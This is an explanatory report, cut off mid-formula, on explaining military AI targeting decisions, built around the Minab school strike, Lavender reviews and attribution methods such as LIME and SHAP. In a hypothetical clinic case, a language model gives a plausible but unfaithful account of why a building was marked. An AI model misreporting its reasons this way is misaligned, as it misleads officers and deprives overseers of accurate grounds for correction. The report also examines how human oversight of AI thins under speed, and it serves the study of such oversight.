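# Explaining AI decisions in fast military operations, and using AI to check the explanations

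## What does it mean for a military AI system to explain a decision?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, to find and rank possible targets and, in some weapons, to choose a target and attack it. Many of the newer systems use machine learning, in which engineers adjust a very large number of internal settings until the software's outputs fit a set of examples, instead of writing the rules themselves. Such a system can be accurate even though nobody, including its makers, can follow how a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain how these systems reach their outputs. A programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2017 did much to make the field known.

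*Explainability* is the degree to which someone can account for a system's output in terms its user understands. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal workings directly. A list of ten hand-written rules is interpretable because a person can read it and predict the output. A network with billions of settings is not, though someone may still be able to explain one of its outputs. Writers on the subject do not keep to this distinction. For example, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an influential paper on language-processing software, uses the two words interchangeably.

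### Systems that recommend and systems that decide

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. It therefore helps to distinguish kinds of software by what they do. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label with a score, such as "tank, 0.93". Data-fusion software combines many feeds into one picture of an area. One example is MetaConstellation, sold by the US company Palantir. By the company's account, it draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and sends an alert when conditions set by the user are met. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text. It can draft a briefing, summarise a radio intercept, or write out reasons for another program's recommendation.

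These are all decision support systems, which gather and analyse data and recommend options, while a person makes the decision and the software releases no weapons. But some are used very close to the final decision. The Israel Defense Forces use Lavender, which computes a risk score for each person from phone and messaging records, social media connections and changes of address, and its companion Gospel, which picks out buildings and other structures. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, points out that Israel has released little about how the systems work. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts.

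The Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon system covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that an operator supervises and could override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Such weapons predate the current excitement about AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that most autonomous weapons now in service follow fairly clear targeting rules and contain little or no AI. For example, it is easy to explain why a missile that homes in on the radio signature of a radar station flew to that station.

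Whether a system decides or recommends depends on orders as well as engineering. The Altius, a drone built by the US arms maker Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses the case to show how a force can run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Orders can change faster than hardware. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that a Pentagon official said in 2026 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But it also reports that US targeting doctrine approved that April looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates an action and a person monitors it. National Law Review's *Pentagon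 Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered his department to prepare for a separate command for autonomous warfare.

A system's recommendation can largely determine the decision a person makes. Wood and colleagues worry that a system that nominates targets lets people hand over the most serious judgement of all, because the way it frames its output inclines them to accept it. If that is right, the explanation that comes with the recommendation matters a good deal, since it is often the only other thing the person has to go on.

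### One building, two bad explanations

Suppose a decision support system marks a building as a military site, and a targeting officer wants to know why. The cause is an eight-year-old database entry that lists the address as a barracks. Without that entry, the system would not have marked the building. Nobody has confirmed the entry since it was made, and the building is now a clinic.

A language model attached to the system gives three reasons: vehicles in the yard, a perimeter wall and an antenna on the roof. The officer finds all three in the satellite image. The explanation is *plausible*, meaning that its audience finds it convincing. Its statements about the building are true, but it is not *faithful*, because a faithful explanation correctly states what produced the output, and the vehicles, wall and antenna did not produce this one. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of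 systems that answer questions about pictures, draws on an earlier definition that distinguishes a good argument for an answer from an accurate description of how the model reached it. Here, confusing the two could get people killed, because the officer has spent the available minutes on the vehicles and has not examined the old entry.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their civilian example, a judge reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with its explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the program's reasoning. The officer is in much the same position, but has less time and no defence lawyer to challenge the explanation.

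Now suppose the system instead prints the numerical contribution of each of its four thousand inputs. The largest number is for "field 0417", the barracks entry. The printout is perfectly faithful, but the officer can't use it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) attributes failures of this sort to how well the user understands the model's reasoning, which is separate from how convincing the explanation is. Heatmaps, which highlight the regions of an image that counted towards a label, can fail the same way. Wood retells a case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a classifier's heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same, because they showed where the evidence was but not how the classifier interpreted it.

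The officer needed one line: *marked because of a barracks entry eight years old, unconfirmed since*. The entry's age and unconfirmed status are *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from and when someone last confirmed it. Analyzing the model alone could not reveal this information, because the age of an entry is a fact about the database.

The line is a weak argument for a strike, but that weakness is useful because it reflects how the model actually reached its decision. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues more generally that when a model works in an implausible way, a faithful explanation of it will also look implausible, so anyone who grades explanations by how sensible they sound will mark it down. An armed force that chose its explanation software by asking officers which explanations they liked best could end up buying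 the software that gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation about vehicles.

### What a user wants to know

David Gunning presented DARPA's programme to prospective researchers in August 2016. His *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) lists six questions that a user has for an AI system and usually cannot get answered. Each is a request for a particular kind of information, phrased as if to a colleague.

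| Gunning's question | What an answer would contain for the building |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The input that led to the mark: the barracks entry |
| Why not something else? | What would have led to "civilian", or to no mark |
| When do you succeed? | The regions, sensors and building types for which marks have proved right |
| When do you fail? | The known weak spots, such as sites that have changed use |
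| When can I trust you? | Whether this building resembles the cases with a good record |
| How do I correct an error? | Who can change the entry, and which other marks rest on the same source |

An explanation of a single output can answer "why" and "why not", but even a faithful one cannot settle questions of success, failure and trust, which concern the system's behaviour over many cases. Those require somebody to run tests and keep the results. Correction had an uncertain place in the programme from the start. In Gunning's slides, the aim of conveying how to correct mistakes is marked "(perhaps)", and correctability appears under extra credit in the list of measures. Correction is hardly an extra in the case of the building, because the same neglected database may have led to fifty other marks.

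The briefing also defines the end user as someone who depends on the system's decisions, recommendations or actions, and who needs to know the reasons for them in order to trust and manage the system appropriately. Gunning gave the researchers two test problems, each with a different user. In the first, an analyst searches large stores of images and text. The system recommends items and explains why it picked some and not others, and the analyst decides which to pursue. In the second, an operator sends autonomous vehicles on missions. The operator gets the explanation in an after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened and what to change, and uses it to decide which tasks to delegate next time.

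### Before, during and after

Before a system is used, testers and officials have to decide whether to approve it, and they may have months to do so. They want to know how it behaves in general, including what it does with each kind of input and where it fails. International law already requires part of this, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. But testers and officials cannot forecast each individual decision. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, imagines a drone that maps unknown tunnels. However reliable the drone is, the people who launch it cannot know what it will encounter, so they cannot know exactly what it will do. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the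 tunnels, and that the useful question is what the drone will do *given* certain conditions. He adds that trying to explain every possible decision in advance would produce either a list too long to help anyone or a shorter one that left out the case that mattered.

During the decision, people have only minutes or seconds, and the explanation has to concern the particular building under consideration. How useful it can be depends on the human's role. Military writers describe a human as *in* the loop when they control at least some of the system's functions or targeting decisions, *on* the loop when they can override a system that otherwise runs by itself, and *off* the loop when they have no part in the decision once the weapon is under way. When the human is off the loop, nobody is there to read an explanation, and Wood concludes that it has no value at that moment. A human in or on the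 loop can read one, but a short explanation may omit the factor that the system got wrong, and a full one may take longer to read than the engagement lasts or require a software engineer's training to understand.

Afterwards, an inquiry or a repair team may again have weeks, so the explanation can be long. But an account of why the system marked the building in March has to draw on the model, the database and the images as they stood in March. If nobody saved them, an explanation that engineers generate in June describes a different system. Drone swarms may be harder to review, since Wood and colleagues suspect that a swarm could reach decisions in a way so alien to people that it complicates any later review. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends that units appoint an officer to document AI flaws and user mistakes, much as the services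 already document accidents. Such records feed into the next round of testing.

### Who reads the account

The operator needs to see the single line about the barracks entry on the screen before acting. A commander is accountable for many such decisions and needs to know how often marks of this type are wrong, and whether the force should use the system in this area at all. Under US doctrine, commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use.

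A military lawyer has to judge whether the attack discriminates between military objectives and civilian ones. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026) lists as its first unresolved problem whether an AI process can count as discriminating when nobody can explain its outcome. Investigators, such as those looking into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, need logs and provenance records that have survived, and access to them, which the system's owner may not want to give. Engineers can use the four thousand numbers that were no use to the officer. Wood thinks engineers, not the people who deploy a system, benefit most from explainability, but many defence ministries would not accept that claim.

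The remaining reader of an explanation is another AI system. It can read a long technical account in the time an officer needs to read a sentence, so it is an obvious candidate for checking explanations that people have no time to check. The US doctrine already anticipates AI that corroborates target information by comparing data from several platforms, and targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg hoped for automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with anomalies going to a person. Such a check might well have found the clinic, but it would test whether the building is military, not whether the explanation for marking it was true.

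### Can the account be true, and can another AI tell?

How much any of these readers can rely on an explanation depends on whether the system can give a true account of how it reached its output and whether a second AI can tell if that account is true.

It is hard to test whether an explanation is faithful to how a model made its decision, because researchers cannot observe that process directly. They rely instead on indirect signs of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open problem. Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation.

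An explanation can help users make better decisions without showing how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the program when it highlighted words, and they would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the program worked.

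A more promising test asks whether an explanation helps someone foresee what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models in civilian settings, proposes it in this form. An observer sees an input *x* and the model's output *f(x)*, with or without the explanation *E*, and has to guess the output for a slightly altered input *x′*. The value of the explanation is then

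gain = P(correct guess | *x*, *f(x)*, *E*) − P(correct guess | *x*, *f(x)*)

over many altered inputs. A faithful explanation should make the gain positive. Take the vehicles out of the satellite image, and an observer who believed the first explanation would expect the mark to disappear. It stays. Delete the barracks entry and it goes.

The same experiment shows what a second AI would need to check an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be independent of the explanation and able to refute it, since otherwise the explanation can never fail. A second AI that received only the satellite image and the three reasons would find the vehicles, the wall and the antenna, and would pass the false account just as the officer did. To catch it, the second AI must be able to alter the inputs and rerun the first system, or read the database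 itself.

Whether an explanation is faithful to what the model did will seldom have a clear yes-or-no answer. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will depart from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that a strictly faithful method will probably never be found. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a given task or group of similar inputs. For a targeting system, somebody would have to decide how faithful an explanation must be, and might reasonably set a different standard for an isolated radar station than for a building in the middle of a town.

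## What happens to checking when targeting speeds up?

An officer with an hour to spare may question a plausible explanation and find that it relies on an old database entry, but one with four minutes probably won't. Armed forces adopted AI for targeting largely to save time, and some of the time they saved used to be spent on checking. It is hard to say how much, because the published figures on speed cover targets and staff but not mistakes.

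### From finding a target to assessing the strike

The *kill chain* is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American officers often list them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Analysts find a possible target in images or intelligence reports, fix its position and, if it can move, track it. Most of the checks happen in the "target" step. Staff confirm what the object is, choose a weapon, estimate the damage to anything nearby and consult a lawyer before a commander decides whether to approve the attack. If the commander approves, a crew fires, and analysts assess what the weapon hit.

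A mobile missile launcher may go through all of this in minutes. A building usually takes longer, and analysts may have found it and fixed its location years before any war. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe a cycle for planned air strikes in which staff nominate targets, match weapons and aircraft to them, and write the orders for a day's flights. They think AI could greatly shorten the 72 hours of lead time this cycle needs.

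The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* places Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture, and staff use it for work ranging from targeting to command and control. The lawyers and commanders further along the chain therefore probably see a target much as Maven presents it. An entry that was wrong from the start reaches them in the same format as the correct ones.

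Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven does. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. A source quoted in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* said Claude mostly sifted and summarised intelligence reports while people ran the targeting. A reviewer needs to know which account is right, because the first raises the question of why Claude ranked one target above another, and the second raises the question of what its summaries left out.

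### How much faster?

In the best-known example, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The corps' first test of the software, in August 2020, had not gone especially well. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences.

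The comparison is imperfect because the corps's process is mainly for artillery and missiles, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that planning air strikes is considerably more complex. Much else about military computing also changed between 2003 and 2022. More importantly, the figure does not show which work disappeared. The army lost a check if some of the 1,980 people had been examining images to confirm, for example, that a barracks was still a barracks, but it lost nothing if they had all been retyping coordinates from one system into another.

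In the Iran war, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Kane and Chaudhry put the opening tempo at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They also cite the book *Project Maven* for a rate of 5,000 in a single day. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, told CBS News that the turnaround for the next strike could be under four hours.

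These figures don't include the share of targets that staff identified correctly, so they don't show whether the faster process is as good as the old one.

### Minutes per target

Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets. (The numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has published the staffing of the Iran reviews.) Between them they have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes a target. If each target needs three checks in turn, say of the intelligence, the image and the law, each check gets 4.8 minutes:

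minutes per check = (reviewers × hours × 60) ÷ (targets × checks per target)

| Targets in the day | Minutes per target | Minutes for each of three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (13,000 strikes spread over 38 days) | 42.1 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

This assumes that reviewers never stop for meals, briefings or slow-loading files. The force would need 84 reviewers to give each of the 1,000 targets a full hour.

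An average can mislead, though, because a sensible staff would spend more time on some targets than others. If 900 of the targets are easy and take two minutes each, the reviewers have 12,600 minutes left for the other 100, or more than two hours each. Twenty people could then do a careful job, but only if they know which 100 targets are hard. A wrong database entry can make a hard case look easy. For example, a site listed as a naval facility inside a known military compound looks like a two-minute case.

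When hundreds of drones and missiles arrive over a few hours, as they have in attacks on Israel, no human team can decide in real time which to intercept and with what, an analyst told CBS News. The decision on a single missile may take seconds. The US military accepted this in the 1980s, when it fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator has switched that mode on. People use their judgement beforehand to decide when and where to switch it on, and an explanation of a particular shot is useful mainly to investigators.

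An incoming missile must be intercepted before it hits, but a building does not move, so the deadline for striking it comes from the attacker's plan. People who argue for faster targeting sometimes cite the urgency of missile defence to justify speed in other kinds of attack. There can be good reasons for a tight deadline, such as the planners' aim in Iran of paralysing the armed forces before Tehran could respond. But commanders chose that deadline, so they could in principle have struck the less urgent sites a day later and used the time to check them again.

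### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. The Corps's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The American record still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

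One US analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. Nobody corrected the database. Senator Kaine's office complains in its *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026) that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target after the analyst had raised concerns. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery in use was seven years old. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, by which time the football pitch had already appeared in commercial images, so old pictures may be only part of the explanation.

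In the last days of February 2026, analysts were hurrying to update the records of thousands of targets. According to *Culisele atacului american*, Antena 3's Romanian account of reporting by CNN, they started with mobile targets and the sites they considered most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Fixed sites had lower priority, and many targets went onto the strike list with information more than ten years old. If the analysts had ranked targets by how likely their records were to be wrong, rather than by the danger they posed to US forces, a fixed site with a decade-old entry would have been near the top.

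Staff fed the Minab entry into Maven with the others, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. On 28 February two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds while classes were in session. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News, whose findings appear in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

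Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that an accumulation of smaller decisions led to the strike. They said some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, and some had expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials did not make clear why staff expected this. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

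Palantir may well be right about the contract, but the staff's mistake is still the kind that explainability is supposed to prevent. Gunning's list of questions for DARPA included "When do you fail?", and a true answer here would have been that Maven might not detect an outdated entry. Staff can learn that once, in training or from a label, without an explanation of any particular target.

Few of the people most likely to ask about civilians were left. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who was likely to be there and looked for less risky ways to strike. Hegseth cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one, though SAN reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts. No member of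 the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attribute this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake. But someone whose job is to find out who is inside a building has more reason to look for a playground than someone checking the coordinates of a naval facility.

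### The inquiry

The US at first denied striking the area. A preliminary internal review then found American forces responsible, as NPR confirmed. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, which analysts completed within a week, cover basic matters such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. One US official told him that the separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace it, but another source said both could have gone ahead together. Investigators interviewed service members, but Centcom restricted the results to a handful of officers, so staff still choosing targets in Iran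 could not learn from them.

The investigators gave Centcom their findings in April. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the US had broken its duty to check, as far as it could, whether the site was military. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

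The Pentagon had still not published its own report in mid-October 2026. Officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although the Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions that would force its release. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* reports that an Iranian vice-president said in late November that Tehran was pursuing legal proceedings over the strike in the United States and four European countries. Until the Pentagon's report appears, the account of what happened inside Centcom rests almost entirely on anonymous officials, some of whom may have had reasons to blame the software, the commanders or the staff cuts.

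### What a line about provenance could have done

The Minab case seems well suited to the remedy from the clinic example, a single line of provenance. The line might have read, *marked as a Revolutionary Guard facility on an old database entry, no recent imagery reviewed*. It would have directed a reviewer with only a few minutes to the weak point. Comparing the entry with a recent satellite picture might take less than five minutes if one is at hand. In images from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the school yard.

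But CNN's reporting suggests that the military already had something close to this line. Three sources said that the targeting system contained messages warning that the information was years old and needed verifying again, and that a senior officer had to approve such a target before it went on the list. Two of the sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises the same report and says the alerts were in the Pentagon's target-development platform.

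This is hard to reconcile with the account of staff who expected Maven to flag stale data, which it did not do. Both accounts can be true if the warnings reached senior commanders but not the people working in Maven. The two groups would then need different fixes. Staff who never saw a warning needed better software, or at least a better understanding of what their software did. An explanation of the data's provenance would not have told commanders anything new if they had seen the warning and gone ahead anyway.

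Many of the targets had information more than ten years old, so the commander may have faced warnings about age on a large part of the list rather than a single alarming message. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carried the warning, each took half an hour to recheck, and the staff had 240 hours available. Rechecking them all would take 300 hours, so the commander would have to postpone some strikes, find more people or override warnings in bulk. Someone under orders to deliver an overwhelming first day will be tempted to override them. A warning that covers most of the list also does little to distinguish the school from the other targets.

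A recent review date can also mislead. If the military kept revalidating the site, a "last reviewed" field might have shown a fairly recent date, which would have reassured a reviewer. The record therefore has to include what the last reviewer looked at. A reviewer would have reason to accept the entry without checking further if it read "reviewed 2024 against imagery of that year", but not if it read "reviewed 2024, no new imagery".

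Even a perfectly faithful explanation of how the system used its data would have omitted the analyst's crucial note, because the note was not in the data. To find it, somebody had to connect the two databases or search outside the one Maven relied on. Palantir did not add a tool for re-reviewing the underlying intelligence until after the strike.

From the entry's provenance, a reviewer could probably have seen that it was a poor basis for an attack, but not that the building was a school. Provenance also could not have made a commander wait. Faster targeting made all of this worse, but the record had been wrong for years before targeting sped up, and the reviews that failed in peacetime had no 24-hour deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) notes that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and much more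 was feasible between 2019 and 2026 than on the eve of the war.

### Twenty seconds

Nobody has said how long the last reviewer at Minab looked at the entry, but a review time has been reported for Lavender, the Israeli system that computes risk scores for people. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender in Gaza. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack. The officers said that the main check was confirming that the marked person was a man, and that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

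At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. If the officers' error rate is right, about 100 would be mistakes. Confirming that each target is male would expose only the mistakes in which Lavender had marked a woman or someone had attached the wrong voice to a phone. A male civilian whose phone records resembled a militant's would pass however many times the check was repeated, because it does not cover the reason for his score.

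The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described its information systems as tools for analysts. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives.

The two statements conflict less than they first appear to, because the army was describing what its rules require and the officers were giving their own account of what they did. A rule can require an independent examination even when the pace of work leaves time for only a glance. Outsiders can't tell from interviews and a press statement how thorough the reviews were, but the army could help by publishing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many targets they refused. Very few refusals could mean either that the targeting system is excellent or that reviewers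 aren't checking its targets.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions AI has helped to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Lavender officers' account is an example of how little human approval can involve.

### When the software takes the first step

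In current practice a human starts each action. The April 2026 US targeting doctrine foresees AI doing this under human monitoring, and predicts that AI will shorten the time from sensor to shooter and raise the tempo of operations. NDTV quotes the doctrine as saying that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and its appendix on the history of automation in targeting insists that automation does not replace human thinking. It says that using AI in this way requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The doctrine is unclassified but unpublished, and the latest version open to the public dates from 2018.

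When people monitor strikes instead of approving them, a shortage of reviewers can let strikes go ahead unexamined instead of delaying them. Suppose each of the 1,000 targets in the earlier example needs half an hour of review. Twenty reviewers can handle 480 in their 12 hours. If a person has to start each attack and reviews each target properly, the other 520 wait. If the software starts the attacks and a person can only intervene, the other 520 may go ahead without anyone having looked at them. In practice the difference may be smaller, since a person under enough pressure will approve the remaining 520 without looking. But a person who has to approve each strike can still refuse, and leaves a record of each approval.

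The Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June 2026 it announced new tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, built on a network of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said the network would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. One of the tools is meant to give commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). With more options, reviewers will have less time to check each one, unless the force also finds more reviewers or the agents take over some of the checking and do it well.

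If people can't check every target, they have to rely on tests run before the system entered service, and the Pentagon is rushing those too. Its AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. In May it raised the number of companies authorised to supply such models to its most classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry, who support wider military use of AI, say the department has not added the evaluation staff or facilities to match. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June made the reliability and controllability of these systems one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry say it named no office to lead that work and assigned it no money.

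## How are the outputs of image and data classifiers explained, and where do the explanations fail?

Reporting the age of a record takes only a database, but explaining why a classifier gave a site or a vehicle a high score is harder, because a classifier built by machine learning is usually too complex to read. Engineers therefore use *feature attribution*, in which a second program estimates how much each input contributed to the score. Unlike the reasons a language model writes, these estimates are calculated from the classifier itself, so they look more likely to be faithful. Some are, but researchers have found that several of the best-known methods fail in ways a user would not notice.

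*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes what a user would see in a German design for guarding a military camp. An airborne sensor films several square kilometres around the camp. Software joins the moving dots into tracks and highlights those that stand out, such as any that enter a restricted zone or don't fit the usual pattern of movement. In the scenario, it highlights a fast vehicle to the south and a group approaching from the east. Bars beside each alert show how much the number of objects, their speed and their direction contributed to the threat assessment. The software identifies the group as people with high confidence but cannot determine what they are doing. It scores "playing" and "running" about the same and "digging" a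 little lower. The officer points a camera at the group and sees children playing. Meanwhile, the vehicle has turned towards the camp, and a second camera shows armed people on a truck.

The screens are mock-ups, and the paper reports no trial with officers. Even in the scenario, the camera, not the bars, identifies the children. Even entirely faithful bars could have looked much the same for a group of attackers approaching at the same pace.

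### Which pixels move the score

A *saliency map* colours an image according to how much each pixel matters to a classifier's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*, the rate at which the score *S* changes as pixel *i* gets brighter. Software can compute this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. The drawback is saturation. If the score for "tank" is already near its maximum, making the gun barrel slightly brighter barely changes the score, so the barrel may hardly show up on the map.

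Integrated Gradients, a later method, deals with saturation by starting from a blank baseline image *x̄*, fading in the real image *x*, and adding up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

The values for all the pixels then sum to the difference between the real image's score and the baseline's. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the resulting maps. Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a late layer of the network, where each unit covers a patch of the image, so it produces soft blobs instead of speckle. RISE works without access to the network's internals. It hides random parts of the image many times, records the score each time, and colours most strongly the parts that tended to be visible when the score was high.

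Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB use RISE in another scenario, set on a submarine. A classifier scores a nearby boat at 28 per cent for "training ship", a civilian class, and 20 per cent for "patrol boat", a military one. The heatmap for the military label highlights the front of the boat. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that the boat is civilian and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

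This is about as well as a saliency map can work. It directed a person to the right spot, and the person knew what a harpoon was. But the example is a single picture, hand-picked for the paper. The map also doesn't show whether the classifier confused the harpoon with a gun or reacted to the shape of the bow around it.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works on tables and text as well as images. To explain why the camp's software flagged a vehicle, it makes perhaps 3,000 altered copies of the vehicle's track, some a little faster, some heading a few degrees further from the gate, and runs them all through the classifier. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, counting the copies most similar to the real track most heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation. If speed has a large positive weight,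 faster vehicles score higher among tracks similar to this one.

LIME's explanation depends on how far it varies the inputs. Suppose the classifier raises the threat score sharply at 60 km/h and the vehicle was doing 55. If LIME varies the speed by 2 km/h, the score doesn't change and speed gets a weight of zero, but if it varies the speed by 20 km/h, speed looks like the main cause. Both results describe the classifier correctly over their range, but the officer sees only one, probably without the range. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) lists this sensitivity to the choice of alterations among LIME's known weaknesses, along with the poor fit of a straight line to a model that curves sharply. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs on the same track can also differ. On artificial data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found LIME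 less stable than SHAP, its main rival.

### Sharing out a score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a classifier's score among its inputs, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, whether a database labels a site as military and whether the site has an outer wall. It estimates the chance that the site is military as 0.1 with neither, 0.4 with the label alone, 0.3 with the wall alone and 0.9 with both. How much the label adds to the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 depends on which input is added first, so Shapley's rule averages the label's contribution over the possible orders.

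| Order of arrival | Label adds | Wall adds |
|---|---|---|
| Label, then wall | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Wall, then label | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The shares sum to the full rise of 0.8. For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

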